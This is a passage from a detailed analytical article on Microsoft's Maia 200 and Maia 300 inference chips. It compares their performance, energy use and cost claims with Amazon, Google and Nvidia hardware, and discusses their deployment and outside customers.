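Nvidia's GPUs can be a little slower in a server. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU B300 system at 108 petaFLOPS in FP4, or 13.5 per GPU.

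### Amazon and Google

Microsoft claims that Maia 200 is three times as fast as Trainium3 in FP4, which is an understatement: by the published figures, it is four times as fast. The figures are in Microsoft's launch table, which heise's *Microsoft Azure* reproduced, but Microsoft doesn't explain the difference in its announcement.

But AWS gives Trainium3 the same peak speed in FP4 and FP8, 2,517 trillion operations per second. Maia's speed doubles from FP8 to FP4, so Microsoft chose the format that shows the widest gap. Maia is twice as fast as Trainium3 in FP8 and slightly less than twice as fast in BF16.

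Amazon's chip still benefits somewhat from FP4, because it can read the smaller parameters faster. Memory bandwidth is the most relevant comparison for decode, and Maia's is 43% higher than Amazon's.

Microsoft's claim about Google's TPU v7 is also true, since Maia 200's peak FP8 throughput is 10% higher. But TPU v7 has 5% more memory bandwidth and 82% more BF16 throughput, which suits it better to training. Whether Maia 200 is "the most performant" custom chip of any hyperscaler, as Microsoft put it, therefore depends on the number format.

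Google publishes neither an FP4 rate nor a power figure for TPU v7. Shrout lists the same rate for FP4 as for FP8, presumably because a chip without FP4 arithmetic can still store parameters in four bits and convert them before multiplying. xpu.pub estimates the chip's power at about 1 kilowatt, based on Google's statement that 9,216 chips need nearly 10 megawatts. If that is right, Maia 200 reaches a slightly higher FP8 peak on about a quarter less power.

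In the sponsored article cited earlier, Shrout interprets Maia's emphasis on FP4 as a bet that small formats will become central to producing tokens efficiently. FP4 helps most in prefill, where arithmetic is the limit, and only with models that stay accurate in four bits. Dighe and Levin write that industry results support FP4, but they give no accuracy figures for models on Maia. When a program uses FP4 only for the parameters and FP8 for the intermediate results, the arithmetic probably runs at FP8 speed, so Maia's lead over Trainium3 falls to a factor of two.

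### Nvidia

Microsoft's launch table covered chips that cloud companies design for themselves, so it left out Nvidia's chips, including the GPUs that Maia would replace in Microsoft's data centers.

Maia 200 compares well with the original Blackwell. The two chips have practically the same peak performance in FP4 and FP8, despite the earlier prediction that Maia would fall well short. Maia has an eighth more memory, an eighth less bandwidth and only about two-thirds as many transistors, on a newer manufacturing process. It needs fewer transistors partly because Microsoft accepted lower 16-bit performance. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists 2.25 petaFLOPS in BF16 for Nvidia's chip, compared with 1.27 for Maia.

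However, Nvidia had already moved on to Blackwell Ultra, which has 48% more FP4 throughput than Maia 200 and a third more memory. Blackwell Ultra's FP8 peak is no higher than Blackwell's, so Maia 200 would still have been level with Nvidia's best chip in an FP8 comparison. It would have trailed in FP4, the format Microsoft used to compare it with Amazon's chip.

Even the FP4 figures aren't fully comparable, because the formats differ. Maia's MX format gives each group of 32 numbers a shared scale, which has to be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses groups of 16 and allows finer scales. If the largest number in a group is 7, MX has to store it as 6 or 8, while NVFP4 can store it as 6.75. Nvidia says NVFP4 often loses less than 1% of accuracy compared with FP8. Some models that work in FP4 on Nvidia's chips may therefore need a larger, slower format on Maia.

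For decode, a rough calculation is more informative than the chips' peak figures. The table below applies the earlier example, a 100-billion-parameter model in FP4 with one gigabyte of KV cache per conversation, to all five chips. The estimates assume full memory bandwidth and at most 30 milliseconds per token.

| | Tokens per second, one conversation alone | Most conversations at once | Tokens per second, whole chip |
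|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 200 | 137 | 160 | 5,330 |
| Trainium3 | 96 | 94 | 3,200 |
| TPU v7, parameters in FP8 | 73 | 92 | 3,540 |
| TPU v7, parameters stored in 4 bits | 145 | 142 | 5,460 |
| Blackwell | 157 | 142 | 5,920 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 157 | 190 | 6,330 |

Maia's lead over Trainium3 shrinks from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.7. Google's chip is slightly ahead of Maia if its software can store the parameters in four bits, but well behind otherwise. Maia produces 10% fewer tokens than Nvidia's Blackwell and 16% fewer than Blackwell Ultra.

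Larger models need many chips, so the links between them also matter. In Nvidia's largest Blackwell systems, 72 GPUs share a switched network, and each can send 0.9 terabytes per second to any of the others. A Maia chip can send slightly more to its three neighbors in the tray, but only 0.4 terabytes per second to the rest of the rack. Nvidia's arrangement is better for mixture-of-experts models, but Maia's costs less because it needs fewer switches.

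Maia looks best on energy efficiency. Dividing the decode results by each chip's maximum power gives 7.1 tokens per joule for Maia, 4.9 for Nvidia's Blackwell and 4.5 for Blackwell Ultra. By that measure, Maia needs 31–36% less energy per token.

Microsoft's own data point to a smaller advantage. The August paper reports an energy saving of 15% compared with any other accelerator in the company's fleet, which by then included Blackwell GPUs. The difference may arise partly because chips seldom draw their maximum power in decode and the rest of the server uses electricity too. SemiAnalysis counts 1.9 kilowatts for each B300 in service, although the chip itself is limited to 1.2 kilowatts in that version. Maia may also need more than its official 750 watts. The table in heise's article gives an estimate of 880 watts, which would reduce the calculated saving to 19–25%. Ahmad and colleagues may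 have had good reason to call Microsoft's figures for arithmetic per watt "dubious", but a saving of 15% would still be valuable where electricity is scarce.

### What does 30% better performance per dollar mean?

A 30% improvement in performance per dollar lowers the cost of each token by about 23%, since 1 − 1/1.3 is about 0.23. If a service costs Microsoft $1 billion a year to run on GPUs, Maia could run it for about $770 million.

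In August Microsoft said, citing "internal data", that Maia 200 cuts total cost of ownership by 30% compared with any other accelerator in its fleet. If that means 30% less for the same work, performance per dollar is 43% better, not 30% as Microsoft said in January. Either the chip's advantage had grown since then, perhaps through better software, or Microsoft worded one of the two claims carelessly.

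Microsoft didn't name the baseline chip. Benson (2026), on the engineering site All About Circuits, took it to be Microsoft's previous AI chip, which would be Maia 100. That is unlikely, because Microsoft's phrase "latest generation hardware in our fleet" more naturally means Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which Azure was already using in 2025. Maia 200 also has almost four times the memory bandwidth of Maia 100, so if it were only 30% better per dollar in decode, it would have to cost about three times as much to own as Maia 100.

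The claim also leaves out the model and the speed of the replies, and both could change the result a great deal. By peak figures, Maia is 16% slower than Blackwell Ultra in the decode example, 32% slower at processing prompts in FP4 and about as fast at processing them in FP8. Microsoft could get quite different ratios from the same two chips by changing the prompt length or the number format.

SemiAnalysis estimates that a B300 costs a hyperscaler $2.26 per hour, including the purchase price, electricity and the cost of capital. For Maia to produce 16% fewer tokens and still be 30% better per dollar, it would have to cost about $1.46 per hour, or 80 cents less. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, all the electricity a B300 uses costs 19 cents an hour, so most of the 80 cents would have to come from cheaper hardware.

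That is plausible, because Microsoft pays Nvidia's profit margin on every GPU but not on Maia. The 30% would then reflect Nvidia's prices more than the quality of Microsoft's design. Microsoft still saves the money, but Nvidia could remove the saving by charging less, and a chip company that had to sell Maia at a profit might have no advantage to offer.

The result also depends on whether Microsoft counts the cost of designing the chip. Suppose the design cost $1 billion and Microsoft makes 100,000 chips that each run for five years. That adds $10,000 per chip, or 23 cents per hour, and reduces the 30% advantage to about 12%. If Microsoft made only 20,000 chips, the advantage would become a disadvantage.

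The comparison also depends on which price is used for Nvidia's chip. SemiAnalysis puts the retail price of a B300 at $3.00 per hour, a third more than its estimate for a hyperscaler. Comparing Maia's internal cost with that retail price would show an advantage of about 30% for Maia even if the two chips were identical. Microsoft probably used its own purchase costs, since it was comparing Maia with hardware it already owned, but it hasn't said so.

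For the same reason, the 30% isn't a discount for Azure customers. heise noted at the launch that Microsoft had not revealed what it would charge to use the chip. NAND Research calls the figure "vendor-claimed", and outsiders can say little more to support it.

### No independent tests

No independent benchmark of Maia 200 appears to exist. In MLPerf, the best-known benchmark for AI hardware, companies run the same models under common rules and submit their results to the industry group MLCommons. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a report on the September round, names AMD, Nvidia and Intel as participants and has no result for Maia.

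SemiAnalysis runs another benchmark, InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX). It measures how many tokens a chip produces at different reply speeds, and uses the results to calculate the cost and energy per token. Microsoft's 30% claim lacks this information, but SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists only chips from Nvidia and AMD.

Mark Gitau, a software engineer at Microsoft, published Azure's results from an earlier MLPerf round, with instructions for repeating them. Azure used Nvidia's Blackwell-based GB200 and reached 847 tokens per second on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. That was within 1% of the best submitters. Microsoft could run the same test on a tray of Maia chips and publish the result.

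Microsoft's engineers write in the August paper that Maia outperformed comparable GPUs and CPUs at multiplying matrices, but they "consciously refrain from a direct comparison" because the paper is about the architecture. The paper includes Maia's results but not the GPU results readers would need to check the claim.

Microsoft needs a public benchmark less than Nvidia or AMD does, because it doesn't have to persuade other companies to buy the chip. MLPerf's models may also differ from the ones Microsoft has tuned Maia to run. Still, Microsoft has advertised the chip's performance and could let others check it.

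### Maia 200 in late 2026

The comparison with Amazon and Google has changed little since January. Amazon's Trainium3 was already on sale when Microsoft launched Maia 200, according to *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (AWS, 2025), and Google Cloud still describes TPU7x as its latest available TPU.

Microsoft's outside suppliers offer stronger competition. According to SemiAnalysis, AMD's MI355X has about the same peak FP4 performance as Maia 200, with 288 gigabytes of memory and 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. In the September MLPerf round, a cluster of 512 MI355X GPUs had the best results on DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese reasoning model.

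Software improvements have also made Nvidia's older chips up to 1.6 times faster since the previous round of MLPerf, according to HardverFokusz.hu. If Microsoft's models gained that much on the GPUs it already owns, the improvement would be larger than Maia's 30% advantage, and Microsoft wouldn't have to buy anything. But Microsoft's engineers will have improved Maia's software in the same months.

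The greater threat is Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In the September round, a system with 72 Rubin GPUs was 95% faster than Nvidia's GB300, which uses Blackwell Ultra. In November, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported that Vera Rubin had more than ten times the previous generation's throughput per watt in a new test of AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Nvidia's improvement from one generation to the next is therefore either about twofold or more than tenfold, depending on the test. A single ratio like Microsoft's 30% is hard to interpret for the same reason.

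Even the smaller of Nvidia's two figures puts Maia's cost advantage in doubt. If Maia's 30% advantage is over GB300, and Rubin is 95% faster than GB300 on Microsoft's models too, then Rubin produces more tokens per dollar than Maia 200 unless it costs at least 1.5 times as much to own as GB300 (1.95 divided by 1.3). With the 43% advantage implied by the August paper, Rubin would have to cost only about 1.36 times as much. Nvidia may well charge that much more for a GPU that does nearly twice the work, in which case Maia 200 would remain the cheaper chip for the models it runs well.

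## Where does Maia 200 run, and who uses it?

Microsoft put its first Maia 200 chips into US Central, an Azure region near Des Moines, Iowa. (A region is a group of data centers that Azure customers select as a single location.) At the launch in January 2026, Microsoft named US West 3, near Phoenix, Arizona, as the next site. Nadella told investors in April that the chip was live in both states.

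In August, The Information reportedly still counted only two US data centers with Maia 200, but two sites can hold many chips. Microsoft had made tens of thousands by then, and 20,000 would fill about 420 racks and use 15 megawatts at full power, while a large AI data center can draw well over 100 megawatts.

By mid-October, Microsoft was deploying Maia 200 across the United States, Europe and Australia, according to Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026). The article doesn't give the sites or number of chips, and some racks may not have been processing requests yet. If The Information's count was right, any chips in Europe and Australia had been running for at most a couple of months.

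Microsoft needs sites abroad more for legal reasons than for speed. A message from Paris to Iowa and back takes roughly a tenth of a second, which hardly matters when a reply takes several seconds. But many European companies and public bodies require their data to stay in Europe, so Microsoft can't process their requests in Iowa.

### Announced, scheduled and running

In its launch post, Microsoft mostly described planned uses for Maia 200. It said the chip "will serve multiple models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and would lower costs for Microsoft 365 Copilot and for Foundry, the service through which businesses build on AI models. Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which develops the company's in-house MAI models, would use the chip for synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

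Some reporters described these plans as already under way. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200, its 'powerhouse' accelerator* reported in January that Microsoft was already using the chip for Foundry and Microsoft 365 Copilot. DataCenterNews US reported that the first systems were running new models from the Superintelligence team. The Foundry claim was probably premature, because in October Guthrie still listed Foundry among the services that would use the chip later. Microsoft may have run trials for Foundry in January, or TechRadar may have read "will serve" as "serves".

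The table shows the position after Microsoft's October announcements.

| Workload | In the January launch post? | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes | Running, if Guthrie's "Microsoft Copilot" includes it |
| Features in Teams | No | Running, according to Nadella |
| MAI models: synthetic data and reinforcement learning | Yes | The team uses the chip, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed these two tasks |
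| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | Yes | OpenAI models are running, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed this one |
| Foundry | Yes | Scheduled for the end of 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | No | Scheduled for the end of 2026 |

Guthrie said that Maia 200 was serving production workloads "including Microsoft Copilot". Microsoft has used that name for several products, so this could mean the consumer assistant or the paid version in its office software. Nadella also mentioned Teams, an office product, so the paid version probably runs on the chip.

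The evidence for GPT-5.2 is less direct. Peddie reported in October that the chips run OpenAI, Microsoft and open-source models, but did not list versions. Microsoft could have moved to a newer OpenAI model by then, since it can change the model behind Copilot without renaming the product.

Microsoft could truthfully say that Copilot is running on Maia whether the chip handles 1% of Copilot's requests or nearly all of them. Peddie notes that the company hasn't given Maia's share of its AI work in requests, computing power or money.

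Nadella gave one figure from production, saying that Maia 200 delivers up to 1.7 times more tokens per watt in Teams and Copilot. If that means 1.7 times as many, each token takes about 41% less energy. The August paper claimed a saving of only 15% over any other accelerator in the fleet. The two figures are compatible if Nadella was comparing Maia with older GPUs or quoting the best result from several services. For example, Maia 200 has almost twice the memory bandwidth per watt of an H100, so a gain of 1.7 times over that chip would be unsurprising.

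### Using a model on Maia and renting a Maia server

An Azure customer could use Maia in two ways. In the first, the customer sends a prompt to a model in Foundry or Copilot, and Microsoft's software chooses the hardware that processes it. The customer pays for tokens or a monthly subscription and may never know which chip was used. Microsoft has to prepare only the models it offers, and it can send requests back to GPUs if something goes wrong on Maia.

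In the second, the customer rents the server itself, usually by the hour, and installs its own model and software. The customer has much more control, for instance over the number format and batch size, but must also find or write the kernels and keep the hardware busy.

That last task can greatly affect a customer's cost per token. In the earlier decode example, one Maia 200 produced up to 5,330 tokens per second, or about 19 million an hour. If the chip rented for $2 an hour (an invented price), a customer who kept it full would pay about 10 cents per million tokens. A customer with a tenth as much traffic would pay more than a dollar per million, because the rent stays the same. A customer who buys tokens from Microsoft doesn't have this problem, since Microsoft can fill the chip with other customers' requests.

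Renting out servers is also harder for Microsoft than using them itself. Its own engineers can work around a flaw in the compiler or ask the chip's designers for help, but customers expect finished documentation, stable tools and technical support. Microsoft also has to make sure that one customer's code can't read another's data.

Copilot users already have the first kind of access, and Foundry customers should get it after the planned move. The second kind doesn't appear to be on sale. On launch day, Bloomberg reported that it wasn't clear when Azure customers could use servers running on the chip. TechInformed found no public product listings, prices or release dates for such servers. In October, Peddie reported that Microsoft had named no outside customers.

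Microsoft did not change this at its Ignite conference in November 2026. Kishan (2026), in *Ignite 2026*, presented the company's latest custom chips on behalf of Azure's computing division. He introduced Maia 300 with Microsoft's forecasts of its efficiency and throughput. For Cobalt 200, the company's new general-purpose processor, he said that customers can rent machines in 14 regions, with 23 planned by the end of the year, and that Amadeus, Databricks, InMobi, OpenAI and Snowflake already use them. The highlights in InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) include the Cobalt machines but no Maia servers.

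Microsoft is willing to rent out its own chips, and its Cobalt processor has well-known customers. But Cobalt is an Arm processor, and much ordinary software already runs on Arm. A customer can often move a program to Cobalt by recompiling it, whereas moving a language model to Maia can mean rewriting and tuning its most important kernels.

### What the software preview offers

Outsiders who join the software preview get the programming tools, simulator and cost calculator described earlier. Microsoft invited them to begin "early model and workload optimization", but didn't offer time on real chips in its launch announcement.

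With these tools, a startup could check whether Maia's ready-made kernels cover every operation in its model. It could then write any missing kernels in Triton, check the results in the simulator and estimate how efficiently the code would run. That is enough to decide whether moving to Maia would be worth the effort. But a simulator is far too slow to serve a model to users, and it can't show how thousands of chips behave under heavy traffic.

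Outsiders who join the preview are therefore preparing for hardware they can't yet rent. An academic who studies compilers may not mind, and Triton code for Maia can be partly reused on GPUs. A startup with few engineers has much less reason to take part until it knows the rental price and when rentals will begin. Microsoft benefits either way, because outsiders will try unusual models and find faults that its own small set of models never triggers.

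### The talks with Anthropic

In May 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was reportedly in talks with Microsoft about renting servers with Maia 200 chips for inference. A deal would have made Anthropic the first known outside customer for Maia chips.

Documents for Anthropic's planned stock market listing show total commitments of $895.4 billion, almost all for computing capacity and infrastructure. ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026) reported the figure, citing The Information. Anthropic is buying on such a scale that it has good reason to consider every chip it can get, especially one that might produce tokens more cheaply than a GPU.

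It's also better prepared for an unfamiliar chip than most customers, because it already runs Claude on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as on Nvidia's GPUs. And it's large enough to afford the software work. Suppose moving a family of models to Maia takes 50 engineers a year and costs $25 million in total, and inference then costs 10% less. A company that spends $1 billion a year on inference would save $100 million a year, but a startup that spends $10 million would save only $1 million a year and wouldn't recover the cost before the chip was out of date.

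Microsoft would have gained more than rent from Anthropic's use of Maia. Microsoft's performance claims for the chip rest on internal data, and a demanding customer's choice of Maia over other chips would have been better evidence than another specification sheet. Outside orders would also have spread the design costs over more chips, and Anthropic's engineers would have tested the hardware with models that Microsoft and OpenAI hadn't designed.

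Both companies also had reasons for caution. Microsoft can't use a Maia chip for Copilot while renting it out, so renting makes sense only if the income exceeds what Microsoft would save by using the chip itself. Anthropic would have had to adapt its most valuable software to tools still in preview, with help from a company that develops competing models.

Nothing public shows that the talks led to an agreement. Claude became generally available on Azure at the end of June, but it ran on Nvidia hardware, which Mujtaba (2026) identified as the GB300 in *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure*. This doesn't rule out a later move to Maia, since customers who use Claude through Azure wouldn't necessarily notice.

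In November, ServerNews reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent a further $4.3 billion of capacity from Microsoft, but it didn't connect the agreement with Maia. At the invented price of $2 an hour per chip, the whole sum would rent about 49,000 Maia 200 chips for five years. Microsoft may well have made no more than that by August, when it also needed the chips for its own services. Most of the new capacity is therefore more likely to be GPUs, unless Microsoft plans to supply part of it with later Maia chips.

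### Google's and Amazon's outside customers

Google has rented TPUs to cloud customers since 2018, and Amazon has rented out its Trainium chips for years. Anthropic is now among the largest users of both. In October 2025, it announced plans to use up to one million TPUs. The same month, Amazon opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips built with Anthropic in mind. Each figure is many times the number of Maia 200 chips Microsoft had made by August 2026.

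Anthropic's listing documents include commitments of $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, together about a quarter of the total. These sums don't directly measure demand for custom chips, because both companies also rent out Nvidia GPUs. Both are also major investors in Anthropic, which gives it reasons besides hardware quality to buy from them. Still, Anthropic's engineers have had to make Claude work well on both companies' chips, and have given Google and Amazon several years of outside feedback.

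Outside customers also make a chip program less dependent on its owner's products. Google can rent TPUs it doesn't need for its own services to customers whose models already run on them. If Copilot grows more slowly than Microsoft expects, Microsoft has to find another internal use for the spare Maia chips or leave them idle.

Microsoft may not see this as urgent while its own services can use every chip it gets. Maia 300, planned for 2027, is also meant to support internal AI services, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026).

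## What does Maia 300 change?

Maia 200 has far more arithmetic capacity than decode can use, because the chip spends most of each step waiting for memory. Its fast links connect only four chips. Microsoft addressed both limits in Maia 300, due in 2027. The table uses Microsoft's specifications, as given by Peddie and in ServerNews' *Microsoft представила ИИ-ускорители Azure Maia 300* (2026).

| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 | Increase |
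|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB | 33% |
| Memory bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s | 157% |
| Peak, FP4 | 10.1 petaFLOPS | 13.8 petaFLOPS | 36% |
| Peak, FP8 | 5.1 petaFLOPS | 6.9 petaFLOPS | 36% |
| Links to other chips, each way | 1.4 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 14% |
| Maximum power | 750 W | 950 W | 27% |
| Chips per rack | 48 | 96 | 100% |
| Chips in the largest group | 6,144 | 12,288 | 100% |

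Schilling (2026), in *Microsoft Maia 300*, puts the chip's power at 1 kilowatt, which is probably the same figure rounded up.

### From one die to several

Maia 200's die was already about as large as TSMC's machines can print. For Maia 300, Microsoft divided the processor into several dies, called chiplets, in one package. Four do the computing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (2026), and TSMC makes them on its 2-nanometer N2P process. Two more move data in and out of the package, and a control chiplet manages power and collects operating data. The memory controllers are also separate from the computing dies.

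The circuits that send signals to memory and other chips shrink much less on a new process than arithmetic circuits do, so making them on N2P would waste expensive silicon. Several dies also have a longer combined edge than a single die, which leaves more room for HBM stacks beside them. Maia 300 has eight stacks, up from six on Maia 200.

The drawback is that a computing die now reaches a nearby HBM stack faster than one on the far side of the package, so software has to place each block of data close to the die that will use it. Programmers and compilers for Maia already manage the SRAM themselves, and this adds to their work. Kernels tuned for Maia 200 will probably need retuning.

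### Why bandwidth grew more than arithmetic

In the fullest case of the earlier decode example, Maia 200's arithmetic units ran at about 11% of capacity, so Microsoft used most of Maia 300's modest increase in power and silicon to move data. According to its specifications, Maia 300 has twice Maia 200's memory bandwidth per watt, but only 7% more FP4 arithmetic.

Most of the extra bandwidth comes from HBM4. Each stack in Maia 300 delivers 2.25 terabytes per second, nearly twice as much as a stack in Maia 200, and there are a third more stacks. But each stack still holds 36 gigabytes, so total capacity rose by only a third.

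As a result, Maia 300 can read its entire memory in 16 milliseconds, about half the time Maia 200 takes. On Maia 200, a large batch can reach the usual limit of 20 to 30 milliseconds per token before it fills the memory, but on Maia 300 it fills the memory first.

This makes compact storage more valuable, and Maia 300 adds formats that use fewer than three bits per number. Three bits can represent only eight values, so the chip uses these formats for storage and converts the numbers to a wider format for arithmetic. Borkar and Dighe wrote in their announcement, quoted by SiliconANGLE, that "narrower representations reduce memory footprint and data movement".

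Storing values in 2.5 bits would save the most memory in the KV caches. With the decode example's 50 gigabytes of FP4 parameters and one gigabyte of 8-bit cache per conversation, Maia 300 has room for 238 conversations. Storing the parameters in 2.5 bits would free 19 gigabytes, enough for 19 more. Storing the caches, rather than the parameters, in 2.5 bits would make room for about 760 conversations in all. Such coarse rounding could also make the answers worse, by an amount that depends on the model.

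### A larger group of fast links

On Maia 200, the heaviest traffic has to stay within a tray of four chips. Maia 300 uses direct links only between pairs of chips and connects all 96 chips in the rack through switches. Engineers can therefore split a model's matrices across many more chips without sending partial results through a much slower part of the network.

The rack has 24 trays of four chips. Each tray contains an ordinary processor, memory, storage and cooling, so the rack doesn't need separate trays for them. Six switch chips in three more trays handle the traffic. A second layer of switches joins up to 128 racks over optical links. Maia 200 already used one Ethernet network within and between racks, but Maia 300's software can change how much bandwidth each kind of traffic gets, according to SiliconANGLE.

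A full rack draws up to 167 kilowatts, about as much as 14 racks in the older data centers that supported 12 kilowatts per rack. Liquid removes more than 80% of the heat, but the rest could exceed 30 kilowatts, close to the maximum for all the Maia chips in a Maia 200 rack. As before, Microsoft can connect the rack to a building's water supply or put a heat exchanger next to it. A full group of 128 racks would need 21 megawatts, not counting the second layer of switches and the building's cooling.

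### Separate pools for prompts and replies

A long prompt can delay replies to other users on the same chips. With the 100-billion-parameter model, one Maia 300 takes at least 1.9 seconds to process a 128,000-token prompt at its peak FP4 rate. The other replies would stop for that long unless the software processed the prompt in small pieces between decode steps, which would slow both the prompt and the replies.

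Operators can avoid this by giving each phase its own pool of chips:

1. A group of chips in the prefill pool processes the prompt and builds its KV cache.
2. The group sends the cache over the network to a group in the decode pool.
3. The decode group adds the conversation to its batch and writes the reply, while the prefill group starts on another prompt.

The transfer has to be fast. For Llama 3 70B, the cache for 128,000 tokens is about 42 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. An H100 usually has 50 gigabytes per second for traffic outside its server, so it would need more than 0.8 seconds to send the cache. A Maia 300 using all its links at once would need 26 milliseconds. In practice, some links lead only to the neighboring chip, but several chips can send parts of the cache in parallel, and they can start before prefill ends.

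The right sizes for the two pools depend on the service. A service that summarizes documents might receive prompts of 5,500 tokens and write replies of 500. At peak rates, it would need about 2.4 prefill chips for each decode chip. A service running a reasoning model might instead receive 500 tokens and write 5,500, which would require about 50 decode chips for each prefill chip. A fixed split would leave many chips idle in at least one of the two services.

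Peddie reports that Microsoft sizes the pools independently on Maia 300 and can use spare chips in other racks without changing the kernels. Because both pools use the same chip, Microsoft could also move chips between them as traffic changes. But using the same chip gives the prefill pool a lot of expensive HBM4 bandwidth it seldom needs.

### Seven times the tokens per rack

Microsoft says a full Maia 300 rack will produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack, with more than 2.5 times the performance per watt. Microsoft can measure Maia 200's performance on working racks, but Maia 300 is not yet in production, so these comparisons are forecasts.

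The new rack holds twice as many chips, so each chip would have to produce 3.5 times as many tokens. Memory bandwidth per chip is only 2.6 times as high, so the rack's total bandwidth is about five times as high. The rest of the increase in tokens would apparently have to come from other improvements.

But output can grow faster than bandwidth when replies have to be quick. At every step, a chip must read all the active parameters, however few conversations it serves, and it can read those conversations' caches only in the time left over. With a tight time limit, Maia 200 can serve few conversations, so faster memory makes a bigger difference. The table applies this to the decode example, assuming full memory bandwidth and no network delays.

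| Longest time allowed per token | Maia 200, tokens per second | Maia 300, tokens per second | Gain per chip | Gain per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 5,330 | 14,900 | 2.8 times | 5.6 times |
| 20 ms | 4,500 | 14,900 | 3.3 times | 6.6 times |
| 18 ms | 4,220 | 14,900 | 3.5 times | 7 times |
| 10 ms | 2,000 | 13,000 | 6.5 times | 13 times |

So a sevenfold gain is believable for decode, even without choosing an extreme case. The design changes Microsoft names could raise the gain further: smaller storage formats, new vector instructions for steps such as softmax (which turns scores into probabilities), and SRAM that keeps more data close to the arithmetic units. At the 30-millisecond limit, making the caches on Maia 300 about 20% smaller would raise the gain from 5.6 to 7.

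Prefill will probably speed up less than sevenfold, because the Maia 300 rack's peak arithmetic is only 2.7 times Maia 200's. The vector instructions may help Maia 300 get closer to its peak, but probably not close enough to make up the difference. Suppose a Maia 200 rack spends half its time on prompts and half on replies. If Maia 300 processes prompts 2.7 times as fast and generates replies seven times as fast, the total gain is 3.9 times. Agents that repeatedly read long documents and write short answers would gain less.

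The two claims also imply a power figure for the older rack. Seven times the output at 2.5 times the performance per watt requires 2.8 times the power, so a Maia 200 rack would draw

$$\frac{167\ \text{kW}}{7 / 2.5} \approx 60\ \text{kW}$$

The Maia 200 rack's 48 chips use up to 36 kilowatts, at the 750 watts each that Microsoft specifies. If the rack draws 60 kilowatts in total, that leaves 24 kilowatts, or 40%, for ordinary processors, switches, fans and power supply losses. In the Maia 300 rack, the chips account for 91 kilowatts and everything else for 76, or 45%. The shares are similar, so the 60-kilowatt figure is plausible and Microsoft's two claims are consistent with each other. But if that figure is right, the new rack has no more peak arithmetic per kilowatt than the old one, and nearly all of the promised efficiency gain has to come from decode.

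### 40% more tokens per megawatt

Microsoft's main claim is that Maia 300 should produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems", or use about 29% less energy per token. SiliconANGLE thinks the phrase probably refers to Nvidia. Both SiliconANGLE and ServerNews present the 40% as Microsoft's estimate.

InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned this measure, and its summary mentions no reply from Microsoft. The baseline is one good reason for doubt. Microsoft's figure of 1.7 times the tokens per watt for Maia 200 is also a comparison with leading GPUs, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster* (2026). If Maia 300 is 2.5 times better than Maia 200, it should beat the same GPUs by more than four times, not 1.4. Microsoft must have used different GPUs or different work for the two comparisons. Even the smaller advantage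 in its August paper, an energy saving of 15%, would put Maia 300 almost three times ahead of the GPUs.

A comparison with Nvidia's GB300 suggests two possible explanations. Citing Reuters, ServerNews gives about 142 kilowatts for a GB300 rack with 72 GPUs.

| Per kilowatt of rack power | Maia 300 | Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 10.3 TB/s | 4.1 TB/s |
| Peak, FP4 | 7.9 petaFLOPS | 7.6 petaFLOPS |
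| Tokens per second in the decode example | 8,600 | 3,200 |

Maia 300 is far ahead of GB300 in decode and about level with it in prefill. An overall lead of 40% would therefore be consistent with a workload in which the Nvidia rack uses nearly 60% of its energy on prefill.

Microsoft may instead have compared Maia 300 with Rubin, the GPU that Maia 300 will compete with in 2027. Both chips have 288 gigabytes of memory, but Maia 300 has about 20% less bandwidth. In the decode example, Maia 300 would still produce 40% more tokens per megawatt if a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs drew about 220 kilowatts. If the rack drew 160 kilowatts, that lead would almost disappear.

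The word "tokens" is as ambiguous as the baseline. At peak rates, one Maia 300 in the example can process about 69,000 prompt tokens per second but write only 14,900, so counting both kinds gives a much higher total than counting only the tokens it writes. A small model also produces more tokens per megawatt than a large one on the same hardware. And "megawatt" could refer to the power the racks use, the maximum the operator has to reserve for them, or the supply to the whole building, including its cooling. Microsoft could remove most of the ambiguity by stating which model it used, the prompt and reply lengths, the reply speed and where it measures power.

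Even if the claim is right, lower energy use saves little money by itself. By the earlier estimate for Nvidia's B300, electricity accounts for 19 cents of the $2.26 that a hyperscaler pays per hour, so cutting the energy per token by 29% would lower the total cost by only 2.4%. The gain is worth much more at sites where Microsoft can't get more power, because 40% more tokens per megawatt means 40% more tokens from the site.

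## Has Maia reduced Microsoft's dependence on outside suppliers?

Maia has so far reduced Microsoft's dependence on outside suppliers very little. Microsoft had made tens of thousands of Maia 200 chips by August 2026, while it buys Nvidia GPUs by the hundreds of thousands. Its plans for Maia in 2027 are much larger and could make Maia the main chip behind Microsoft's own products. Even then, Microsoft would need TSMC and the memory makers as much as it does now, and in some ways more.

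### What a custom chip replaces

| | Nvidia or AMD GPU | Maia chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia or AMD | Microsoft, with some outside components |
| Basic software | Mostly the GPU maker | Mostly Microsoft |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | TSMC |
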